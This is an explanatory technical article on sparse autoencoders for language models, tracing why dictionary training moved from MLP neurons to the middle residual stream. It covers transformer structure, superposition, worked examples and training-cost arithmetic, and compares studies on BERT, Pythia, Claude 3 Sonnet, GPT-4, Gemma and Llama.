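# Why sparse autoencoders for large language models moved from MLP neurons to the middle residual stream

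## Where in a transformer a dictionary can be trained

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those activations into parts that a person can interpret. The parts form a dictionary, a long list of directions of which only a few are active on any given word. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations of trained networks.

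Two studies from Anthropic did much to establish the method. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on the MLP neurons of a one-layer language model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained them on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial model, partly to save computation and partly because of the features they expected to find there.

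### One block, two additions

A transformer cuts its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and maintains one running vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table, and a stack of blocks then changes it. Each block makes exactly two changes, and both are additions. With $x^{(\ell)}$ for the stream after block $\ell$,

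$$\tilde{x}^{(\ell)} = x^{(\ell-1)} + a^{(\ell)}, \qquad a^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(x^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

$$x^{(\ell)} = \tilde{x}^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}, \qquad m^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde{x}^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The attention layer moves information between positions, so its output $a^{(\ell)}$ at one token depends on the stream at that token and at earlier ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) handles each position separately. Real models also rescale the vectors before these layers, and the equations include this step in Attn and MLP.

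Substituting each line into the next gives the stream at any depth $L$ as one long sum:

$$x^{(L)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big(a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 blocks. After block 13, the residual stream at each token is the sum of 27 vectors: the embedding, thirteen attention outputs and thirteen MLP outputs. The sum is linear, but every term after the embedding is a nonlinear function of the stream before it. Nobody can work out from the sum $x^{(13)}$ alone which layer contributed what.

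### Three sites and their widths

The MLP has an interior of its own. In its simplest form it first multiplies the stream by a matrix that leads into a wider space, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and then multiplies by a second matrix that leads back:

$$n = \sigma\big(W_{\mathrm{in}}\,\tilde{x} + b_{\mathrm{in}}\big), \qquad m = W_{\mathrm{out}}\,n + b_{\mathrm{out}}$$

A common choice for $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of $n$ are the MLP neurons, also called hidden activations, and $m$ is the MLP output. Writers often use "the MLP" for either $n$ or $m$, and both are easy to confuse with the stream $x$, to which the block adds $m$. A dictionary trained on $n$ describes what the layer computes, one trained on $m$ describes what the layer adds to the stream, and one trained on $x$ describes what the model has accumulated by that depth.

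The widths also differ. Elhage and colleagues put the usual ratio at four MLP neurons for every dimension of the residual stream, and Gemma 2 2B follows it, though its documentation is confusing. *Gemma 2*, by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team (2024), lists a stream width of 2,304 and a "feedforward dim" of 18,432, which looks like eight neurons per dimension. The configuration file on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, *gemma-2-2b / config.json*, has 9,216 instead. Gemma 2's MLP computes two projections of the stream, passes one through a smooth relative of the ReLU, and multiplies the two together entry by entry. The larger figure evidently counts both projections, since *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2024) shows each projection in the 27B model at 36,864, half the 73,728 that *Gemma 2* lists. The parameter count confirms the smaller figure for the 2B model. With 9,216 neurons per MLP, the weights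 of the attention layers, MLPs and normalisation steps add up to 2,024,517,888, exactly the non-embedding count reported in *Gemma 2*. With 18,432 neurons they would come to about 3.7 billion.

| Site | Contents | Width in Gemma 2 2B | Width in the one-layer model of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | values inside one MLP, after the nonlinearity | 9,216 | 512 |
| MLP output | what one MLP adds to the stream | 2,304 | 128 |
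| Residual stream | the embedding plus all outputs so far | 2,304 | 128 |

The step from neurons to output loses information. A matrix that maps 9,216 numbers to 2,304 must send at least 6,912 independent directions to zero, so changes in the neurons along those directions don't affect the rest of the model. A dictionary trained on the neurons may use latents to represent such changes. Training on the output avoids this, but it also removes the information about which neurons produced the output.

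*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), an open collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, covers three sites in each block: the attention heads' outputs before the attention layer's final matrix, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP. It does not include dictionaries for MLP neurons. Gemma 2 normalises each layer's output as well as its input, and the MLP dictionaries were trained on the output after the output normalisation, which is exactly the vector that the block adds to the stream.

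### Superposition

Dictionaries are needed because a single neuron, or a single coordinate of the residual stream, rarely stands for one recognisable thing in a language model. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in their small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script", and the working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. A space of 2,304 dimensions can hold at most 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular.

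Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the effect in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning usually inactive, the network stored more than two, with some interference between them.

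Five features can be represented as directions in a plane, 72 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the resulting vector's dot products with the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each and applying a ReLU leaves only the first, reduced to 0.69. If the first and third features are both active with strength 1, the dot products are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5, and the largest belongs to the second feature, which is inactive. The scheme therefore works only if features are sparse enough that such collisions are uncommon.

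This argument does not depend on the site, because superposition can arise among an MLP's neurons, in its output and in the residual stream.

### The sparse autoencoder

Undoing superposition means finding the directions when all one has is a large sample of activation vectors. A sparse autoencoder does this with two matrices. The encoder maps an activation vector $x$ of width $n$ to a much longer vector $f$ of $M$ entries, called latents, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from $f$. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used,

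$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_1$$

Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one latent's direction. The first term of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ penalises poor reconstruction. The second sums the latents' activations, which favours reconstructions that use few latents, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of every column at one. Templeton and colleagues instead multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its column, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate.

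Suppose the activations have width two and the dictionary has three latents, with directions $d_1 = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, $d_2 = (0.8,\ -0.6)$ and $d_3 = (-1,\ 0)$. Let $x = (3.4,\ 1.2)$, which is $3d_1 + 2d_2$, and set $\lambda$ to 0.1 and $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ to zero. The encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with each direction and subtracts 0.05. The dot products are 3, 2 and −3.4, so after the subtraction and the ReLU the latents are 2.95, 1.95 and 0. The decoder returns $2.95d_1 + 1.95d_2 = (3.33,\ 1.19)$. The squared error is 0.005 and the penalty is 0.49, so the loss is 0.495.

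Neither coordinate of $x$ means anything by itself here, since the 3.4 mixes contributions from both active latents. The reconstruction is also not unique, because there are more directions than dimensions. For example, $3.6d_1 + 2.8d_2 + d_3$ gives exactly the same vector, and only the penalty, 0.74 against 0.49, rules it out. The perfect reconstruction from two latents, with activations 3 and 2, has a loss of 0.5, slightly worse than the imperfect one, so the penalty pushes every active latent a little below its proper value.

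Later designs try to avoid that bias, and Lieberum and colleagues describe two of them. TopK autoencoders keep the $K$ largest latents and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU autoencoders, the type in Gemma Scope, leave a latent unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and set it to zero otherwise. Their penalty counts the active latents, regardless of size. Both designs separate which latents are active from how strongly they activate. Lieberum and colleagues also prefer "latent" for a learned unit and keep "feature" for whatever the model itself represents. The Anthropic papers do not make this distinction, which matters whenever a latent does not match a feature.

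The expansion factor is the ratio $M/n$, which was 1.5 in the example. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with expansion factors from 1 (512 latents) to 256 (131,072 latents) and did most of their analysis at 8. The factor depends on the site as well as the dictionary size, so 16,384 latents give a factor of about 7 on Gemma 2 2B's residual stream but under 2 on its neurons.

### Natural axes, and a stream without them

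The individual entries of an activation vector may be meaningful, or they may be arbitrary coordinates for a point in space. Elhage and colleagues (2022) call a basis privileged when the architecture itself singles out the axes. At least in theory, MLP neurons have a privileged basis and the residual stream does not.

The nonlinearity in an MLP makes its neuron axes special. A ReLU acts on each entry separately, so its result depends on the choice of axes. Applied to $(1, -1)$, it gives $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes $(1.41,\ 0)$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. Because the axes matter, it is reasonable to ask what a particular neuron responds to, even if the answer is often a mix of unrelated things.

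No such operation acts on the residual stream directly. Layers write to it and read from it through matrices, so if one layer writes through $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ and a later one reads through $W_{\mathrm{in}}$, the connection between them is the product $W_{\mathrm{in}}W_{\mathrm{out}}$. For any rotation $R$, replacing $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ with $R\,W_{\mathrm{out}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ with $W_{\mathrm{in}}R^{\top}$ leaves this product unchanged, because $R^{\top}R$ is the identity. Rotating this way throughout the model changes the stream's coordinates but not the model's predictions. Coordinate 700 of the stream should therefore be no more meaningful than a direction picked at random.

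In trained models, some coordinates of the residual stream do stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a 200-million-parameter model with a 1,280-dimensional stream and found 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values in a typical layer. They also measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are and should equal 3 if features point in random directions. It was far higher, but fell almost exactly to 3 when they rotated the activations. They ruled out normalisation and rounding error as causes and tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. A follow-up on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation, as small models trained with plain gradient descent instead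 of Adam showed no privileged basis in the stream. The preferred axes are therefore a by-product of training, and models do not seem to need them, since models trained with random rotations of the stream in the 2023 experiments performed essentially as well as the ordinary one.

A sparse autoencoder does not need privileged axes. If all the activations are rotated and its matrices are rotated to match, the latents and the loss are unchanged. But neurons are useful for comparison, because one can check whether a dictionary trained on MLP activations has found anything that the neurons did not already show. When Bricken and colleagues checked, their latent for Arabic script had sizeable weights on at least 27 neurons, and the single neuron that tracked it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated the work on another one-layer model,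 found that 92% of latents were spread densely over the neurons and only 4% corresponded to a single neuron. The residual stream has no comparable set of ready-made units for such a check.

### Why the one-layer study chose the neurons

Bricken and colleagues had a more basic reason for working on neurons than the convenience of a baseline. Elhage and colleagues had shown in 2021 that a one-layer transformer with attention and no MLP can be understood without interpreting any hidden state. Its output is a sum of separate paths from input tokens to predictions, and the weights along each path multiply into matrices that a person can inspect. Adding an MLP prevents this because the matrices on either side of its ReLU can't be multiplied together. Bricken and colleagues therefore called the MLP neurons of a one-layer model "the activations we can't avoid needing to decompose".

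The residual stream of a one-layer transformer gives a dictionary much less to decompose. Before the attention layer, it is just the embedding. After attention, it is the embedding plus the outputs of the attention heads, which are linear in the embeddings once the attention pattern is known. After the MLP, the only step left is the unembedding, the matrix that turns the stream into scores for the next token. Bricken and colleagues noted that the same decomposition would work on a residual stream, so their method did not require MLP activations, but their model had no deeper stream in which the results of many nonlinear layers had accumulated.

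Having one layer helped in other ways. A small model probably has fewer features, so small dictionaries that take little compute to train might cover them. The team could also train the transformer on 100 billion tokens, far more than a model of its size needed, in the hope of cleaner representations. A latent's effect on the output was also easy to compute. Ignoring the normalisation step, multiplying the latent's direction by the MLP's output matrix and then by the unembedding gives the change it makes to the score of every possible next token. The Arabic latent raised the scores of tokens that help spell Arabic characters. This was independent support for the interpretation, because the autoencoder had been trained only on activations, with no information about the model's predictions.

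Most of this does not carry over to deep models, and the 2023 paper acknowledges that its results might be less likely to generalise because of its near-linear setting. Later blocks in a deep model process the output of an early MLP, so a single matrix product no longer gives a latent's full effect on the prediction. The argument from necessity also no longer favours one site, since it applies equally to all 26 sets of MLP neurons in Gemma 2 2B, 239,616 neurons in all.

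## Which sites were chosen from 2021 to 2026, and the reasons given

Researchers working on deep models therefore have to choose a site on other grounds, and several groups had chosen the residual stream before Anthropic did. The field as a whole did not start from MLP neurons, so Anthropic's move in 2024 was a change in its own practice.

### Residual stream dictionaries before 2024

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) decomposed the outputs of all twelve layers of BERT, an early language model from Google. They fitted a single dictionary to the vectors from every layer because the residual stream at any layer is a running sum of what the lower layers have added. They used iterative optimisation, rather than an autoencoder, to find a small set of non-negative coefficients for each vector. This is slower than a trained encoder but serves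 the same purpose.

Sharing one dictionary across layers let Yun and colleagues follow a single direction through the network. For every direction, they averaged the 1,000 largest coefficients at each layer, and these averages rose and fell smoothly across layers. One direction responded to the word "left". At layer 0 it responded to all senses alike, and by layer 4 it had nearly separated the verb, as in "he left the room", from the rest. A classifier that used only this coefficient identified the verb with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%, against 96.3% for a BERT model fine-tuned to tag parts of speech. Most directions whose averages peaked after layer 6 captured longer patterns, such as a run of consecutive adjectives. Bricken and colleagues later described this dictionary as undercomplete, meaning it had fewer directions than dimensions, although Yun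 and colleagues wrote that theirs would typically have more.

Some of the first work with sparse autoencoders moved from the MLP to the residual stream within a few months. According to Bricken and colleagues, Logan Smith trained an autoencoder in 2023 on one MLP layer of a six-layer model and found interpretable latents, including one for the dollar sign in LaTeX equations. He then applied the same approach to the model's residual stream. Hoagy Cunningham then scored latents from both sites automatically and found them substantially more interpretable than neurons. Bricken and colleagues do not say why Smith changed sites.

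In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) described a method that can take activations from the residual stream, the MLP or the attention layer. They mainly studied the residual streams of two small Pythia models, which are 512 and 1,024 dimensions wide. They noted this choice in a footnote but did not explain it. The closest they came to a reason was a remark in the introduction that there is little cause to expect features to line up with individual coordinates of the residual stream. If so, a method that looks for other directions has more to offer there than among neurons, though they did not develop this argument.

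Cunningham and colleagues tested their latents by having a language model describe each one from text that activated it, then predict its activations on other text from the description alone. They scored each latent by the correlation between predicted and actual activations. In the early layers the latents scored far above single coordinates, random directions, and the directions found by principal and independent component analysis. The advantage over independent component analysis had disappeared by layer 4, and in the final layer the latents had hardly any advantage at all. They suggested that the autoencoders may work less well in late layers, that late latents might be more complex, or that these latents might be better explained by their effect on the model's output, which the scoring did not take into account. Their results therefore depended on depth, though they did not have to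 choose a single layer.

They also used the same weights for the encoder and the decoder, which halves memory use. They reported that this did not hurt performance on residual stream data but caused some loss on MLP data.

### Anthropic between October 2023 and May 2024

After its one-layer study, Anthropic at first continued to train dictionaries on MLP activations. In the January 2024 *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, Jermyn, Conerly and colleagues reported results for an eight-layer transformer. The latents in the last layer resembled those of the one-layer model. They fired in simple situations, often on a single token, and predicted plausible next tokens. Earlier layers had more abstract latents, such as one for text with strong negative emotion. The researchers had the impression that layers 4 to 6 held the most high-level latents, but they had not counted carefully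 and had searched preferentially for latents relevant to safety.

The same edition contains an argument against moving to the residual stream. Chen and Olah had trained one-layer models with a penalty that made the neurons fire rarely, hoping that each neuron would then have one meaning. In one such model a neuron responded to three unrelated kinds of input, and no other neuron distinguished between them. The model could still tell the three apart because its output layer also read the rest of the residual stream. Chen and Olah considered analysing the residual stream, or making it sparse, instead of the neurons, but wrote that "this is less natural since the residual stream does not have a privileged basis". They added that anyone who wants to understand the MLP as a component should prefer superposition inside the MLP to superposition shared between the MLP and the stream.

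Cunningham and colleagues had cited the same property of the stream as part of their motivation for searching for directions. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The method that Chen and Olah were discussing uses a penalty that pushes individual coordinates towards zero. Its effect depends on which coordinates the model uses, so a privileged basis matters a great deal for it, whereas a sparse autoencoder doesn't need one. Chen and Olah's preference for keeping superposition inside the MLP depends instead on what one wants to understand.

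By spring the team was working at both sites. In the April edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues studied how dictionary quality improves with more computation, using the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer as their test case. In a separate note on training methods, Conerly and colleagues listed results for MLP and residual stream dictionaries from that depth, each with 131,072 latents. At the same penalty strength, the residual stream dictionaries used fewer latents per token and preserved somewhat less of the model's performance. Conerly and colleagues presented these figures as evidence that their new training recipe worked across sites, and did not conclude which site was better.

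### The reasons stated for Claude 3 Sonnet

The following month, Templeton and colleagues published their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and explained the choice of site in a short passage.

- Cost: the residual stream is smaller than the MLP layer, so training and running an autoencoder on it takes less computation.
- Cross-layer superposition: working on the stream "in theory" helps with features that several layers produce jointly.
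- Abstraction: the authors "reasoned" that the middle layer was likely to contain interesting, abstract features.

The arguments from compute and cross-layer superposition favor the residual stream over an MLP at any depth. The expectation of abstract features favors the middle of the network, but it would equally support training on the MLP neurons of a middle layer. All three works cited for this expectation concern MLPs: the January note on the eight-layer model, the earlier Anthropic paper *Softmax Linear Units* on more interpretable neurons, and a video about the MLP neurons of a 40-layer model.

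*Scaling Monosemanticity* states as fact that the residual stream is smaller than the MLP layer, but it is much more cautious about cross-layer superposition. Its discussion of limitations describes the focus on the stream as an attempt to "partially sidestep" the problem. The team hoped that the contributions of earlier layers add up in the stream, so that one dictionary may be enough to separate them, but features partly represented by later layers would remain impossible to interpret properly. The same paragraph says that the team would ideally train transcoder-style dictionaries for the MLPs, which would predict what an MLP does instead of reconstructing activations. In May 2024, then, the team did not regard the residual stream as the permanent place to apply the method.

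*Scaling Monosemanticity* does not list among its reasons that every later layer reads from the residual stream, which would make the stream a natural place to look. It does describe the stream as the sum of all previous layers' outputs, but uses this to support its point about cross-layer superposition. Yun and colleagues had relied on the same additive structure three years earlier to justify sharing a dictionary between layers. That Anthropic chose the stream because later layers read from it is a reasonable inference from the architecture, but not a reason the paper gives.

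Another possible explanation is that the team had tried both sites and found that the residual stream worked. The paper's author contributions credit Hoagy Cunningham, with help from Adly Templeton, with having "de-risked" the use of the residual stream instead of MLP neurons for Sonnet's architecture. Cunningham had also led the 2023 study of residual streams and may have brought the practice with him, but the credit establishes only that someone checked the method at the new site before the large training runs. The list doesn't include what he measured, or whether the dictionaries on the stream were better or merely good enough.

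Templeton and colleagues do not support their three reasons with a comparison of dictionaries trained at different sites, but they do compare their dictionary's latents with individual neurons. Every MLP below the middle layer writes into the residual stream, so a dictionary trained there could in principle just recover the neurons of earlier layers, which would make it pointless. To rule this out, they correlated a random subset of latents from their smallest dictionary with every neuron in all preceding layers. For 82% of these latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. They then scored 100 random latents and 100 random neurons with an automated procedure similar to the one Cunningham and colleagues had used, and the latents were significantly more interpretable on average.

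This is good evidence that the dictionary was worth training, but it doesn't show whether a dictionary trained on the same layer's MLP neurons would have been worse, since, judging from the one-layer study, that dictionary would also have outperformed single neurons.

### The three dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues trained three ReLU sparse autoencoders at this one site, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. They usually call them the 1M, 4M and 34M dictionaries. Before training, they rescaled the activations so that their average squared length equalled the width of the stream, and they set the penalty strength $\lambda$ to 5.

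With the input width fixed, the computation needed for training is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so a larger dictionary must be trained for fewer steps if the amount of computation stays the same. The team varied both in smaller runs and found that the lowest achievable loss fell roughly as a power law in the amount of computation. As computation increased, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. The team used these results to choose the number of steps for the 34M run. They chose the learning rates similarly, by extrapolating from smaller runs and then testing a narrow range.

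In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. In the smallest dictionary that is fewer than 3 latents in every 10,000. Many latents never became active at all. The authors called a latent dead if it did not activate once in a sample of 10 million tokens, and the share of dead latents rose steeply with size:

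| Dictionary | Latents | Dead | Live latents (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million |

The 34M dictionary therefore had only about 4.3 times as many usable latents as the 4M dictionary, though it was about eight times as large. The team expected better training procedures to reduce the waste.

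The dictionaries were trained on text similar to part of Sonnet's own pretraining data, with no images and no conversations in the format Anthropic uses to fine-tune its assistant. Sonnet can process images, and many latents that activated on the name of a thing in text also activated on pictures of it. Templeton and colleagues took this as an encouraging sign that the dictionaries generalised beyond their training data.

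*Scaling Monosemanticity* does not report the width of Sonnet's residual stream or of its MLP layers, and Anthropic treats the model's size as confidential. These widths would help in judging the choice of site. Without them, nobody outside the company can calculate the expansion factors of the three dictionaries, or how much computation Anthropic saved by using the residual stream as the smaller input.

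### GPT-4 and the question of depth

A month after Anthropic, OpenAI published its own large dictionary in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024). It was an autoencoder with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4's residual stream activations over 40 billion tokens. The layer was five-sixths of the way through the network, much deeper than Anthropic's. The paper used the same relative depth for a series of smaller models that share GPT-4's design. For GPT-2 small, an older open model, it used layer 8 (counting from zero), the ninth of twelve blocks and so three-quarters of the way through.

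They wanted a late layer because they expected it to hold many features without yet being devoted to predicting the next token. Like Anthropic's argument for the middle layer, this is an expectation about what a given depth holds. It does not explain why they preferred the residual stream to an MLP, and they mention neither compute nor cross-layer superposition when describing their choice.

Both teams wanted to avoid the last layers, where a model's internal state is mostly about the next token, but they differed over how far back to go. If the most abstract features are in the middle, as expected, that favours a layer about halfway through. A later layer is better if the model keeps adding useful features until it begins to prepare its output, in which case the best choice is the last layer before that preparation starts.

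The OpenAI dictionary had far fewer dead latents, only 7% by the definition that Templeton and colleagues had used. That left about 15 million live latents, more than Anthropic obtained from a dictionary twice the size. Gao and colleagues attribute the low share of dead latents to their training method, so it should not be credited to the deeper layer. In their method, the encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, and an extra loss term trains dead latents to model whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct. Without such measures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die.

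### Dictionaries for every layer

Other groups avoided choosing a single layer. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) returned to the design of Yun and colleagues but replaced the older optimisation method with a sparse autoencoder. Working mainly with Pythia models, it trained a single autoencoder on residual stream vectors taken after every block, treating the vector at each layer as a separate training example. A text of 1,000 tokens passed through a six-layer model yields 6,000 examples, each as wide as the stream. The paper studied how attention and MLP layers transform the model's intermediate representations, so it left out the input embeddings, which no block has yet changed.

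Researchers who wanted to trace computations from one layer to the next tended to train several dictionaries per block. Zhengfu He and colleagues studied Othello-GPT, a small model trained to play legal moves in the board game Othello. According to a digest of outside research in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, they trained separate dictionaries on the word embeddings, MLP outputs and attention outputs, which sum to the residual stream, but not on the residual stream itself. Samuel Marks and colleagues studied a six-layer Pythia model. According to Anthropic's April 2024 summary, they trained dictionaries on the residual stream as well as the MLP and attention outputs, then treated the latents as the nodes of a circuit.

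A study's purpose seems to explain its choice of site at least as well as its date does. Templeton et al. and Gao et al. wanted to know whether the method would work on a very large model and what concepts it would find there, and a single point in the residual stream was enough for that. Circuit analysis has to identify which layer did what, and the residual stream alone does not show this. The division isn't strict, since Cunningham et al. traced connections between latents using only residual stream dictionaries, by removing latents in one layer and observing which latents in the next layer responded.

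The large public collections serve both purposes by covering several sites in a block. Gemma Scope covers its three sites in every layer of the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 and in some layers of the 27B version. Llama Scope, which Zhengfu He and other researchers released in October 2024, contains 256 dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Each of the model's 32 layers has autoencoders for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output, plus a transcoder, all in two sizes. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and gives transcoders a much larger role alongside the autoencoders. None of these collections covers MLP neurons, the site used in the 2023 study.

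| Work | Model | Site | Depth | Reason given for site or depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues, 2021 | BERT | residual stream | all layers, one dictionary | each layer's vector is a sum of earlier contributions |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 | Pythia-70M and 410M | mainly residual stream | separate dictionaries by layer | none given with the choice |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | one-layer transformer | MLP neurons | the only layer | the activations that analysis cannot avoid |
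| Anthropic, January 2024 | eight-layer transformer | MLP neurons | several layers | extension of the one-layer study |
| Templeton and colleagues, May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | residual stream | halfway | cost, cross-layer superposition, abstract features |
| Gao and colleagues, June 2024 | GPT-4 | residual stream | five-sixths | many features, not yet specialised for the next token |
| Gemma Scope, 2024 | Gemma 2 | attention heads' outputs, MLP output, residual stream | every layer of the 2B and 9B models | broad coverage for other researchers |
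| *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, 2024 | mainly Pythia | residual stream | all layers, one dictionary | interest in how layers transform representations |
| Llama Scope, 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | residual stream, attention output, MLP output, transcoders | every layer | broad coverage for other researchers |
| Gemma Scope 2, 2025 | Gemma 3 | autoencoders and transcoders at several sites | every layer | broad coverage for other researchers |

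## Training cost: the width of the residual stream against the width of the MLP

Simple arithmetic can test only one of the three reasons that Templeton and colleagues gave, the compute needed to train and run an autoencoder.

### The cost of one autoencoder

An autoencoder with $M$ latents, trained on activations of width $n$, has an encoder matrix with $nM$ entries and a decoder matrix with another $nM$. The biases add only $n + M$ numbers, so

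$$\text{parameters} \approx 2nM$$

In a straightforward implementation, every training token requires six operations of $nM$ multiplications each. Two are the encoder and the decoder. The other four belong to the backward pass, which computes gradients for the decoder matrix, the latents, the encoder matrix and the bias that the encoder subtracts from its input. Over $T$ tokens,

$$\text{multiplications} \approx 6nMT$$

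Doubling the activation width increases training compute as much as doubling the number of latents or tokens. Training takes three multiplications per parameter per token, roughly the same as for a language model, so parameter counts are a fair guide to how an autoencoder's training compute compares with that of the model under study.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues discussed applying their method to large models and gave the example of an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons. With an expansion factor of 100, the autoencoder needs a million latents and about 20 billion parameters. The table compares this with a residual stream of 2,500 dimensions, based on the usual ratio of four MLP neurons to one stream dimension. The stream columns are illustrative calculations and do not describe any particular model.

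| | MLP neurons | Stream, same number of latents | Stream, same expansion factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Latents | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |
| Expansion factor | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Parameters | 20 billion | 5 billion | 1.25 billion |
| Multiplications per training token | 60 billion | 15 billion | 3.75 billion |
| Storage for 8 billion activations at two bytes a value | 160 TB | 40 TB | 40 TB |

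Training on the residual stream takes a quarter of the compute needed for the MLP if the dictionary keeps its million latents, and a sixteenth if it keeps its expansion factor, because the number of latents then shrinks along with the width. A quarter is the safer estimate, since the other assumes that a site a quarter as wide has a quarter as many features to find, which nobody has established. Bricken and colleagues listed as an open question whether the best expansion factor stays constant as models grow.

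They also warned that training an autoencoder could cost more than training the original model. Gemma 2 2B shows how this could happen. It has 9,216 neurons per MLP, close to the 10,000 in the example, and about 2 billion parameters outside its embeddings. A 20-billion-parameter autoencoder for just one of its 26 MLPs would be ten times the size of the model, so training it on a tenth as many tokens would take as much compute as training the model. Bricken and colleagues expected that the autoencoder might need at least that many tokens, since rare features appear only in a large sample of text. An autoencoder with a million latents on the residual stream would be smaller, but still two and a half times the size of the model.

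Storing the activations is a separate expense. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues stored them on disk at four bytes a value, twice the precision assumed in the table. Eight billion activations from one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took about 100 TiB, and all sites and layers of the 2B and 9B models took about 17 PiB. They calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than running the model again to regenerate them. Storage grows in proportion to width and does not depend on the number of latents, so the neurons of the same layer would have needed about 400 TiB. The disk read rate, which already had to exceed 1 GiB per second to train a single autoencoder on the 9B model at full speed, would also have been about four times higher.

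### Dividing compute between latents and training steps

Choosing a site fixes $n$, and the team must then decide how to divide its compute between $M$ and $T$. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues used a method from Anthropic's April 2024 notes, in which Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues borrowed the idea of scaling laws from language model training. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's loss to its size, data or compute.

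The procedure starts with many small training runs. The same amount of compute can train an autoencoder with one million latents for 400,000 steps, two million for 200,000, or four million for 100,000. The team trains an autoencoder at each combination, finds the one with the lowest loss, and repeats this for several compute budgets. It then extrapolates the trend in the best combinations to budgets too large for a sweep. Each token appears in training only once, so the number of steps also determines the amount of data.

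These comparisons use the training loss. Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries with low loss tended to have interpretable latents, but had little confidence that the loss was the best measure. Losses with different penalty strengths are not comparable, so the strength has to stay the same throughout a sweep.

The width also has to stay the same. At a single site, it multiplies the compute for every candidate by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which candidate is best. Losses at sites of different widths aren't comparable, because Anthropic's rescaling of activations gives a wider site a larger squared error to remove. The scaling laws describe how to allocate compute at a site already chosen, and they provide no evidence that the middle of the stream was the best site.

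Gao and colleagues doubted that the lowest error for a given budget is the right target. A larger dictionary reaches a low error more easily because it has more latents to choose from for each token, but researchers train autoencoders for their latents rather than their reconstructions. They therefore also trained autoencoders until the error stopped improving. The number of tokens this took grew roughly as $M^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $M^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. Substituting the GPT-4 figure for $T$ in the cost formula makes the cost proportional to $nM^{1.65}$, so doubling the number of latents roughly triples the compute. They noted that the trend must eventually break, because each latent would be active on fewer training tokens as dictionaries grew.

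### MLP outputs are equally narrow

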